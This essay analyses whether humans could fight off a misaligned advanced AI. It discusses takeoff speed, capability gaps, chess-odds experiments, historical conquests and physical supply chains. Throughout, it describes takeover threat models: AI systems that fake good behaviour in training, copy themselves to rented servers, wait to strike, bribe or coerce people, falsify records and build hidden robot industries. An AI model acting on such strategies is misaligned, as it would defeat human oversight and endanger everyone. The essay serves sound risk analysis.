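# Could humans contest control with a misaligned advanced AI, and how does takeoff speed bear on it?

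## What does it mean to contest control with an AI?

Researchers in AI safety study the possibility that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will pursue goals its makers did not intend and act against people who try to stop it. Much of that work concerns how to prevent such a system from existing. A further question is what would happen if one did exist and began acting on goals opposed to ours. People might switch it off within the hour, spend months hunting for copies of it on other people's computers, or discover that they had lost before they noticed anything. The outcome depends a great deal on how much more capable the AI is than its opponents and how quickly it became so.

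People can contest control with an AI at four stages. Suppose a company runs an AI agent on its own servers to write software. People can first prevent an attempt to seize control, by training the agent to have acceptable goals or by never giving it the access it would need. If the agent tries anyway, for example by copying itself to rented machines elsewhere, they can detect the attempt in the network logs. They can then contain the agent by revoking its passwords, cutting the connection and shutting down the servers. If copies are already running outside, containment has failed, and people have to fight on by tracing the copies, closing data centres and defending whatever the copies attack. By then the agent is a rogue AI, one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. "Conflict" here covers all four stages, while "confrontation" means only an open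 struggle in which people knowingly try to stop, contain or defeat an AI that resists.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word "correction" for people noticing an AI seeking power and stopping it. The effort this requires can vary enormously. In an easy case, a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In a hard case, a system has made so many copies of itself that nobody could destroy them all without something as drastic as shutting down the internet. Carlsmith thinks humanity's corrective efforts might well avert catastrophe.

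An AI that plans ahead can also influence when the contest begins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a misaligned system could fake good behaviour during training and afterwards to gain power later. Carlsmith adds that such a system might behave well long after its release, because seeking power openly is not yet worth the risk of detection, and change course once other events have weakened society. There would then be no attempt for people to detect until the system already had a good chance of succeeding.

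### Misaligned goals and the pursuit of power

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would oppose, and it may be very good at pursuing them. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation. An AI is incompetent rather than misaligned if it tries to make money for its owner on the stock market but loses money because its forecast was wrong.

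Misalignment need not lead to a struggle over control. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The harm may be serious, but the AI doesn't try to obtain more computers or to stop engineers from taking it offline.

Other misaligned systems would have a reason to do both. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, and an AI that people have shut down or given new goals can no longer pursue its old ones. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) identifies it as the most common reason for believing that a misaligned AI might disempower humanity. OpenAI produced a rudimentary case when it trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The agents learned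 to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place because controlling those objects helped them win. Carlsmith concedes that the setting was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the agents.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the same incentive as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects reward along the way. Humans may shut the agent down, but the agent may instead choose an action called Confront, which, if it succeeds, permanently prevents anyone from deactivating it. Confronting reduces the agent's reward by C, which represents the resources the agent uses and the damage it suffers. A misaligned agent in this model has a reward function with no penalty for harming or disempowering people, so only C counts against confronting, and the agent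 gains by confronting whenever it values safety from shutdown more than C. The model makes the incentive clear, but because it reduces the whole struggle to a single number, it leaves open how long the struggle would last and whether people could win it.

### Capability gap, takeover and decisive strategic advantage

The capability gap is the difference between what an AI, or many AIs together, can achieve and what its human opponents can achieve with all their tools. The tools matter because, as Carlsmith points out, an AI may far outperform the best individual workers and still fall short of the best human organisations with the best technology, which may include AI systems that do what people want. There is a wide range of ability between "better than a human" and "able to do anything physically possible", and a system may be at different points in that range for hacking, persuasion and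 manufacturing.

Some people conclude directly from a large gap in capability that humans would lose. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments of speakers on AI risk and attributes to four of them the view that people could not control, negotiate with or contest a far more capable AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a conflict with such an AI would end suddenly.

Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the future against the will of humanity, with or without violence. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A takeover could produce a singleton, but it could also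 leave many AIs competing with each other while humans have no say.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption by AI could cause people to lose control, even if no AI gained the control they lost. The loss could also be too gradual for anyone to recognise as an attack. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that it could happen quickly or slowly. In the slow version he describes, people hand over the running of firms, universities and governments to machines while their own abilities decline. A society on that path might never reach a confrontation, because there would be no single event to resist.

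Bostrom calls an unbeatable lead a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage is relative to the opposition of its time, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would have caused a catastrophe without holding a decisive strategic advantage. A drawn-out conflict seems most possible in the intermediate period, when AI is strong enough to attack but not sure to win.

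How suddenly anyone could gain such a lead is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that any single step in capability would be enough, since AI may improve continuously and rivals may catch up by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. It also accepts that fast progress could open a substantial lead if each AI system discovered more efficient algorithms for the next. But the paper is about rivalry between developers, and its argument applies to a contest between people and AIs only if people can trust the slightly weaker systems on their own side.

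### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea that this could happen very fast goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the repetition this implies, in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and they use the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid growth that might follow.

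The research group AI Impacts reports that Bostrom describes a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. It adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in one year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

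Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build an AI that is almost as capable before the most advanced one, and this earlier AI would already transform the economy and provide almost as much military capability. In the same essay, he puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

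A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very quick. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 1, because a year later AI output is 3 and the total has gone from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, although AI output has gone from about one per cent of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the takeoff would not count as slow, because the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an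 eighth of human output, and the preceding four years would have looked almost normal.

Yudkowsky objects that economic output could fail to reflect what an AI can do. Regulators may keep useful AI off the market for years, but an AI that intends to attack doesn't need their approval. An AI may also conceal its abilities until it can win, in which case output would show little sign of them before the attack. These are strong reasons not to treat output as a direct measure of the capability gap. A report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy uses a measure closer to capability: the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

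Carlsmith distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuous one, in which progress exceeds what people would have predicted from past trends, and from a concentrated one, in which one actor ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else. A takeoff could be fast even if several developers stayed level throughout.

The speed of takeoff is separate from the date it begins. AI might reach human level in 2028 and take fifteen years to go far beyond it, or reach human level in 2060 and go far beyond it within a week. People in 2060 would have had longer to prepare, but once takeoff started they would have only days to learn from the actual systems.

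### What success depends on

Carlsmith argues that whether an AI succeeds in seizing power depends on both its absolute capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it meets. A forecast that considers only the AI's capability is therefore incomplete. How much an AI can achieve by hacking, for example, depends on the cyber defences of its time, which may be much better than today's, partly because defenders will have AI too. An AI that needs new computer chips faces a different obstacle, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide.

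Many AIs of similar strength, with different goals and no common leader, could also collectively disempower people as thoroughly as one dominant system. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have little power over what people do even though no single human institution rules the world. He calls the human position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and also drive most scientific and economic growth, regardless of how fast the takeoff was.

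Humans' chances in a contest for control depend on how far the AI's capabilities exceed theirs and how fast that gap grows, since a gap that people could manage one month may be beyond them the next. Their chances also depend on who controls weapons, soldiers, robots, factories, the power supply and data centres. An AI would have to pay, persuade or coerce people to keep its machines running unless it was what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and expand itself without human labour.

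Finally, the contest depends on how many AIs are on each side. Copies of one misaligned system may coordinate better than any human group, and systems with different goals may join forces or obstruct each other. AIs that do what people want could strengthen the defence, but Carlsmith warns that if keeping an AI aligned costs money or makes it less capable, careful defenders may have to use weaker systems against misaligned ones.

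## Would a large capability gap make a long conflict impossible?

A long conflict requires both sides to know they are fighting and to be able to continue. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 and 2022 that people facing a far more capable misaligned AI would have neither the knowledge nor the means.

### An attack nobody sees coming

Yudkowsky starts by observing that machines can exceed human ability. The program AlphaZero surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after roughly a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky expects general AI to exceed human ability too, possibly too quickly for people to react.

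He then argues that a capable enough AI could turn an internet connection into physical power. In his usual illustration, the AI emails an order for custom proteins to a commercial supplier and pays or persuades someone, who doesn't know who the customer is, to mix them. The mixture forms microscopic machines that build better machines, which spread through the air, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky treats this story as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, since a more capable AI should find a plan at least as good as one a human can think of. But the bound holds only if such machines are possible and the AI can design them with little trial and error. He relies on theoretical studies of nanotechnology to argue that they are possible, and nobody has built anything like them.

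The AI would also need a reason to attack everyone instead of escaping. Yudkowsky argues that it would have one because surviving humans could build a second, equally powerful AI with different goals, which could threaten the first even if humans themselves no longer could.

Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden end also assumes that the AI hides its intentions, since people who noticed them in time could shut it down. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned AI might behave well while it waits for a better chance, and Yudkowsky expects this of an AI that can predict how its operators would react to open hostility. He thinks there could be an earlier stage when the AI plots openly because it hasn't yet realised that it should hide, and developers could catch it then. But he fears they would train away the visible plotting and take its disappearance as proof that the training had worked. He also suspects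 that AI trained to predict human writing will learn to hide early, since much of that writing comes from people who are thinking about what other people think.

Once hidden, the AI can choose when to attack. Suppose it would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if it attacked today. A delay might raise the chance to 99 per cent, and a further delay to 99.9999 per cent. Yudkowsky expects the AI to wait until it would lose more than it gained by delaying again. One drawback of delay he has in mind is that the universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep passing permanently out of reach. A more pressing drawback is the chance that people will switch on a rival superintelligence in the meantime, and that risk would give the AI a reason to attack sooner.

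When the AI attacks, it strikes everywhere at once, because a visible campaign would give people time to try something it hadn't foreseen. In Yudkowsky's version of "slow motion doom", the slow part is the wait before the attack, which people can't see, rather than a takeover they can watch. Their defeat might already be certain for a week, with nothing unusual in the news, before they all die within seconds. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by studying earlier failures, but nobody would be left to study a failure of this kind.

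### Ability without patience, and patience without ability

This argument rules out a long conflict only if the AI would eventually become capable enough to win at once and would wait until then to attack. Either condition could hold without the other. An impatient AI might attack as soon as it had a one-in-ten chance of success. The conflict would then begin in the intermediate period, and people might fight for months, even if the AI could have won at once by waiting. A patient AI might find that human defences improved as quickly as its own abilities, so that its chance of winning never came close to certainty and it never attacked.

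How patient the AI must be depends on takeoff speed. If its abilities surpassed those of its opponents within days, it would hardly need to hide its misalignment. In a slow takeoff, it might have to hide it for years, across many copies, while its developers tested it, compared it with other systems and trained its successors.

An AI probably needs a smaller capability lead to hide from people than to defeat them. An embezzler can deceive an accounts department for years without being cleverer than everyone in it, and an AI only slightly more capable than its overseers could perhaps do the same. An instant victory isn't plausible with so small a lead, so the AI would be hiding without an assured way to win. The outcome would then depend on whether people found it before it acquired one.

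An AI might not wait, for several reasons. Yudkowsky himself accepts that a young AI could try to copy itself onto the internet early if it expected its developers to erase and replace it. He doesn't think this is the most likely scenario, and he would expect the escaped copy to keep hiding while it gathered computing power. An AI could also misjudge its chances. It would have to account for weapons it had never faced and people it had never observed, and an overconfident system would attack before it was ready. If developers trained many misaligned systems, one that overestimated its strength could alert people to the rest.

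An AI's patience also depends on what it wants. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an AI has a strong reason to seize control of everything only if it cares enough about the distant future. She notes that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead and that companies may have little reason to build AI that does. An AI that wanted something by next month would gain nothing from hiding for ten years. Short-term goals therefore make a patient attack less likely, but they don't make a rash one very likely, because an AI with such goals would also have less reason to attempt a takeover at all.

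### How many pieces is skill worth?

Evidence on whether ability can overcome a shortage of resources is easier to find. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He sees no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. But the amateur starts with the same pieces as the grandmaster, and humanity would start with far more resources than a newly built AI.

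In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how many missing pieces would offset a huge difference in chess skill. Elo ratings use past results to estimate how likely one player is to beat another. titotal's rating is about 1100, a master's is about 2200, and that of Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, is 2853. The chess engine Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549. Based on these ratings, titotal would win about one in 1.3 million normal games against Stockfish. titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces, set the engine to maximum strength and played a series of games at each handicap.

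| Pieces Stockfish played without | titotal's advantage in material | titotal's approximate win rate | Rating needed for the same result without odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 90% | 3900 |
| Two bishops | 18% | 50% | 3549 |
| Rook | 14% | 2% | 2750 |

titotal won nine of ten games at queen odds by playing safely and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the conventional count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal began with 39 points against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, so the advantage would grow from 30 per cent to 50 per cent while Stockfish lost the pieces it needed for setting traps. At rook odds the same approach failed. The extra rook sits in a corner until late in the game, so titotal had to play the opening on almost equal terms, and Stockfish usually wore the advantage away before the rook could help.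 It took about 20 games to get a draw and a further 30 to get a win. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every game.

titotal played few games at some of these handicaps, and the win rates are rough. They do show that a player can be hopelessly outclassed and still win comfortably with enough extra material. titotal argues that some imbalance will always be too great for intelligence to overcome, and adds that people allied with a weaker but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent rogue one.

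The amount of extra material needed is less certain than the table suggests. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, so when it starts a queen down, it doesn't look for the moves most likely to confuse an amateur. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions that do something closer to this, including a network trained for games in which the engine starts without a knight, a rook or a queen (Leela Chess Zero, 2024). The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension. The engine often has to give away even more material to create chances for its opponent to make mistakes.

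In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games at knight odds against Komodo, then one of the strongest engines, and won five of them. The later Leela version for knight odds scored 57 points out of 61 in a month of rapid games against opponents with an average rating of 2389, according to Sadler. Leela Chess Zero (2026) reports that Leela's odds versions run on just two graphics cards in home computers.

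Slower games at larger odds are a better test of what careful people can do. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where club players and masters had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine played quickly. Players earned prize money for wins and draws. In 31 games at rook odds, the engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, about a thousand points above titotal's. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with accuracy above 90 per cent. The engine kept positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something.

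According to an estimate in the tournament report, an international master, rated about 2400, would break even against the engine at rook odds with this much time. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, the engine won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 of its rook-odds games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. At queen odds, where titotal had beaten Stockfish easily, a blitz player now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even.

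These results weaken titotal's conclusion without overturning it. Offsetting a given gap in skill took more material when the stronger side had learned to exploit human error, so an experiment with an engine built for ordinary games underestimated the amount needed. The amount also depends on how long people have to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that humans play about 600 rating points better in slow rook-odds games than in blitz ones. An AI that could force people to make decisions in minutes would gain an advantage that it could lose if they had months. Still, even these engines lose at some handicap, since nobody could win with a bare king against a full set of pieces.

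People also need the skill to use their advantages. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder away a piece. Humanity could similarly waste a large advantage if governments failed to agree on what was happening or bombed the wrong data centre.

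### Conquest by small forces

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed three conquests of the early sixteenth century as precedents for a takeover by a small force. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took Malacca, a major Asian trading port, in 1511 with roughly 1,200 men.

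Historians argue that the few hundred Europeans who overthrew empires did not do it alone. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés, and smallpox killed much of Tenochtitlan's population before the final siege. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were ending a civil war. Disease explains little of Afonso's success, because people in Asian ports had long been exposed to the same diseases as the Portuguese. But he too had local help, and he seized ports instead of trying to rule large inland states. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, and anyone who leaves out such failures will overestimate how often a small force wins.

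These cases are relevant to AI even though the conquerors had help from allies. An AI that could win over some groups of people, or exploit a war already under way, would not need to match the strength of all humanity. It might recruit one country against another, much as Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans. The cases are weaker evidence that a conflict would end suddenly, because the conquerors' lead was enough to win, but only after years of fighting. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, and an Inca state held out at Vilcabamba until 1572.

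### What chess and conquest leave out

In chess, both players can see the whole board and know that a game has begun. titotal acknowledges that a real conflict would involve secret information, new technology, betrayal and many more possible strategies, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But titotal also points out that humans could have far more resources. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on human workers for its electricity and computers.

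A reader of titotal's essay replied that the whole argument depends on its "if", because detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence and a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself when it was weakest. The objection is fair, and chess experiments can't answer it, because a chess engine can't hide that it is playing. Chess therefore provides evidence about ability but almost none about Yudkowsky's premise that the AI would conceal itself.

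The conquests involved deception, but both sides were human. The Spanish had steel, horses, ships and experience of overseas conquest, but they were no better than the Aztecs at learning or reasoning. The gap Yudkowsky has in mind might be far wider and could include speed of thought. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would have almost three years of thinking time for each day its opponents had. But an AI without robots can't do physical work itself, whereas Cortés's soldiers could march, fight and find food.

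There is also no Elo rating for a war between people and AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a related idea as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what an AI can do in a particular setting at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. The subtraction makes sense only if both quantities are on the same scale. Rescaling two unrelated measures to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable, and the choice of scale would change the apparent size and growth rate of the gap. The paper offers no calibrated scale and treats the equation as conceptual notation. Without such a scale, we can't tell whether humanity's advantage in resources is large, like an extra queen in chess, or smaller, like an extra knight.

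### Winning by numbers

People could also lose to AIs no more intelligent than they are. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers AIs that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes for the sake of argument that these AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do so, and argues that they would be dangerous because there could be so many of them.

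Training a large AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. In Karnofsky's comparison, they would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each machine.

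The figure of 300 million is dated. Karnofsky took his assumptions from a report by Cotra that estimated the cost of advanced AI by comparison with biological brains, and he supposed that such AI would arrive around 2036. The figure is not an estimate of how many AIs could run today. His method is more durable, because the number of copies depends only on the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation each copy needs. If each copy needed a hundred times as much as Karnofsky assumed, there would be 3 million copies, which is a small fraction of humanity but more than the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves.

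Having large numbers wouldn't help the AIs if people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky expects that the AIs would mostly behave themselves while companies put them to work throughout the economy, and would look for a "headquarters" where they could operate safely. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or falsify a company's records so that the AIs' own work looked like the company's business. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies would protect people, because AIs owned by rival companies might cooperate against all the companies. On warning signs, he compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people often switch quickly from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of success.

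Karnofsky forecasts defeat, but only after a rather long struggle. The AIs' headquarters might become strong enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. People would know that the AIs were seeking independence, but not the full scale of the threat, and they could have months or years to act. His argument is therefore a reason to fear AI of merely human ability, but it does not support the view that any conflict with such AI would end at once. It also depends heavily on coordination among the AIs. If half of the 300 million copies did what people wanted, the attackers would no longer have the advantage in numbers.

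### Does intelligence bring power?

Grace questions the assumption, common to many arguments for AI risk, that greater intelligence leads to greater power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that millions of people built up and from living in a society that lets him use it. Without these, an AI as intelligent as one human would have very little power.

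The same reasoning applies to inventing weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann didn't make the work quick. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person to outdo a whole society's weapons research. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a single, mildly superhuman system wins by inventing new weapons.

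This objection is much weaker against Karnofsky, because the millions of AI copies he describes would be a society. Grace accepts that a group of AIs might together surpass a large number of people, and she guesses that AI would be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. It remains uncertain whether AIs could acquire unwritten knowledge, such as what factory workers know from practice, and how much access they would have to the economy. They may have no right to own property or sign contracts, and their earnings may go to their owners.

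Grace next objects that humans will have better tools too. An AI system that makes art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use image generators. People with AI tools may nearly keep up with AI agents on important tasks that are slow enough to leave time to consult a tool. Grace thinks agents would keep a larger advantage when events move quickly, as they may in much of a war. People would also need tools they could trust, and Karnofsky considers the possibility that the AIs assisting human defenders would side with the attackers.

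There may also be limits to how far anything can outperform humans. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people do, because the atmosphere is chaotic. She makes an exception for contests, where being better than the opponent is enough, so there is usually room for a more capable player to win. Unpredictability might still limit Yudkowsky's patient AI, which can become 99.9999 per cent confident only if waiting removes nearly all doubt about how billions of people and machines will react. Some of that doubt may be impossible to remove, so an AI might have to choose between taking a real risk and never attacking.

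Grace also looks for evidence that intelligence brings control in practice and finds little. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. One objection is that humans are too alike for comparisons between them to reveal much. Grace replies that human ability varies widely in at least some skills. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players may be as large as the gap between amateur play and random moves.

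But the people in these comparisons live under laws and among others who can unite against them. A brilliant person who tried to take over a country would face institutions made up of many people of similar intelligence. This helps explain why cleverness brings a higher salary but not control. The constraint may fail when no institution is anywhere near as capable as its challenger. The evidence from human societies is strongest for the claim that a modest lead doesn't guarantee power. For a gap far outside the human range, both Grace and her critics are extrapolating.

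Grace's most useful suggestion may be to ask how much thinking AI does in total and how much of it serves the AI's own ends. She writes that a set of AIs only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but one as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Between those extremes, the result would depend on how much of the AIs' work people had directed to other tasks. If the total amount of AI thinking grew over decades, people would gain long experience of dealing with attempts to seize power. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could call it overwhelmingly likely.

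### How often people rely on the gap

The argument that a large capability gap puts AI beyond human control is less common in public debate than its place in discussions of takeover might suggest. *Why They Disagree* covers interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models to extract speakers' reasoning step by step and group it by the cause of the danger. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Of the 115 chains of reasoning in the pessimistic catalogue, six, from four speakers, relied on the intelligence gap itself. Another three, from three speakers, relied on the idea that there are no second chances, which includes the step that the weaker side can't contest the outcome.

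The count of six probably understates how much the capability gap matters to pessimists. Their most common argument (14 chains from 12 speakers) is that a misaligned superintelligence would displace people because most possible goals leave no place for them. That argument also assumes a vastly more capable AI. The guests on one podcast are also not a representative sample of experts.

Optimists mostly deny that the gap will open soon. Their most common argument about the pace of AI, which appears in ten chains of argument from ten speakers, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* also compares the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. It traces their disagreement largely to whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether well-behaved AIs could help people recover from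 a failure. They disagree more about whether people will have time to respond than about whether people could beat an AI that was already far ahead.

### Very large gaps and smaller ones

If a patient AI did become able to defeat everyone at once, defences planned for after the attack began would be useless, because people would have no time to launch a missile or disconnect a data centre. The outcome would depend on whether developers had given the AI acceptable goals, kept it from gaining such abilities or discovered its intentions beforehand. Good behaviour would not show that the AI's goals were acceptable, because a patient misaligned AI would also behave well.

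Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish how large the gap has to be. An AI that writes better software than any person may still be far from able to kill or disarm billions of people at once. At smaller gaps, the AI might do terrible damage and still lose, or hold some territory and computers for years without being able to take the rest. Yudkowsky would reply that a small gap won't stay small. He is nearly certain that an AI well above von Neumann's level could improve itself into something vastly more capable, and less certain about AI below that level. The case against a long conflict then depends on how fast that improvement happens and whether people interrupt it.

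Even if people could win one conflict with a misaligned AI, they could not safely repeat it. Suppose many developers built misaligned systems over the years, and people had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt at takeover. If there were a hundred independent attempts, the chance of stopping them all would be only about 37 per cent. People could improve those odds by learning from each attempt, if they recognised it as one and still had the means to prepare for the next.

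## Who would control physical force?

"Physical force" here means control over weapons, soldiers, robots, factories, the power supply and the buildings that house computers. Most of the resources that would favour humans in a conflict with an AI are physical. An AI runs on chips in data centres, which draw electricity from a grid that people operate. Technicians replace failed parts, and drivers and sailors deliver new ones. The most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on Dutch lithography machines and very pure quartz from a few mines. People also hold nearly all the world's weapons.

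An AI would need some of these workers sooner than others. If everyone who runs the grid stopped work, most data centres would probably lose power within days, or somewhat later if they had generators and enough fuel. An AI could go longer without chipmakers, because AI Impacts puts the lifetime of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, at about five to seven years.

What an AI needs also depends on its aim. To survive an attempt to shut it down, it needs only some computers that its developers can't reach. It could rent these, and the technicians maintaining them wouldn't have to know what the computers were running. To disempower people, it would have to defeat or deter armies and police, but it could leave power-station staff in their jobs, as conquerors usually do. To kill everyone without destroying itself, it would have to replace every worker it depended on.

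An AI may be able to rule people long before it can do without them. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could become a singleton without any robots by enslaving people, but would need machines that work without human help to rule a world without people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that an argument for extinction has to explain why scattered populations would all fail to survive or adapt, and evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't explain this.

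### Would an AI that killed everyone destroy itself?

Yudkowsky has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that if this happened in today's economy, the AI would probably lose as well. Power stations would fail and nobody would repair them. The AI's chips would wear out, and it would struggle to make more, because the supply chain for advanced chips is among the most complicated in the world, with only a few companies at each step. Their engineers learned much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience, not from manuals, and other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy.

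A very capable AI might work all this out for itself, but it couldn't be confident of success without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. AI Impacts argues that people would notice the necessary tests more easily than they would notice a deception about the AI's goals. An AI can hide its goals without doing anything visible, but a chip factory needs a lot of equipment, and the people selling it could notice.

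This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. AI Impacts accepts this but notes, as Grace does, that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to attempt a takeover. Some danger remains, since some humans kill others and then themselves.

One reader objected that the argument never considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. One might be for an AI that inherited every data centre to run a tenth of the chips at a time and keep the rest as spares. This might stretch five to seven years of operation into several decades, if the spares kept well. But the AI would still need something to fetch the spares and keep the power on, so the shortage of labour is a more serious obstacle than the shortage of chips.

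An AI could overcome that obstacle by keeping some people at work. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard, because the people with the relevant skills live in many countries and the AI would need all of them to cooperate. But they already cooperate, mostly without knowing each other, because employers pay them. An AI that ruled through existing companies and governments could leave most of these workers in their jobs. It could thus take over without killing everyone, and postpone any killing until it could replace the workers.

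An AI could also build robots before attacking. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* describes an AI that takes power in one country behind a human figurehead, has robots build more robots there, perhaps underground, and only then attacks everyone else. The essay's guess of about a year for this construction looks optimistic, since companies currently need several years to build one advanced chip factory. According to the essay, the country would be most vulnerable to attack at this stage, and it would be difficult to hide a robotic economy that had to grow to a size comparable with the world economy.

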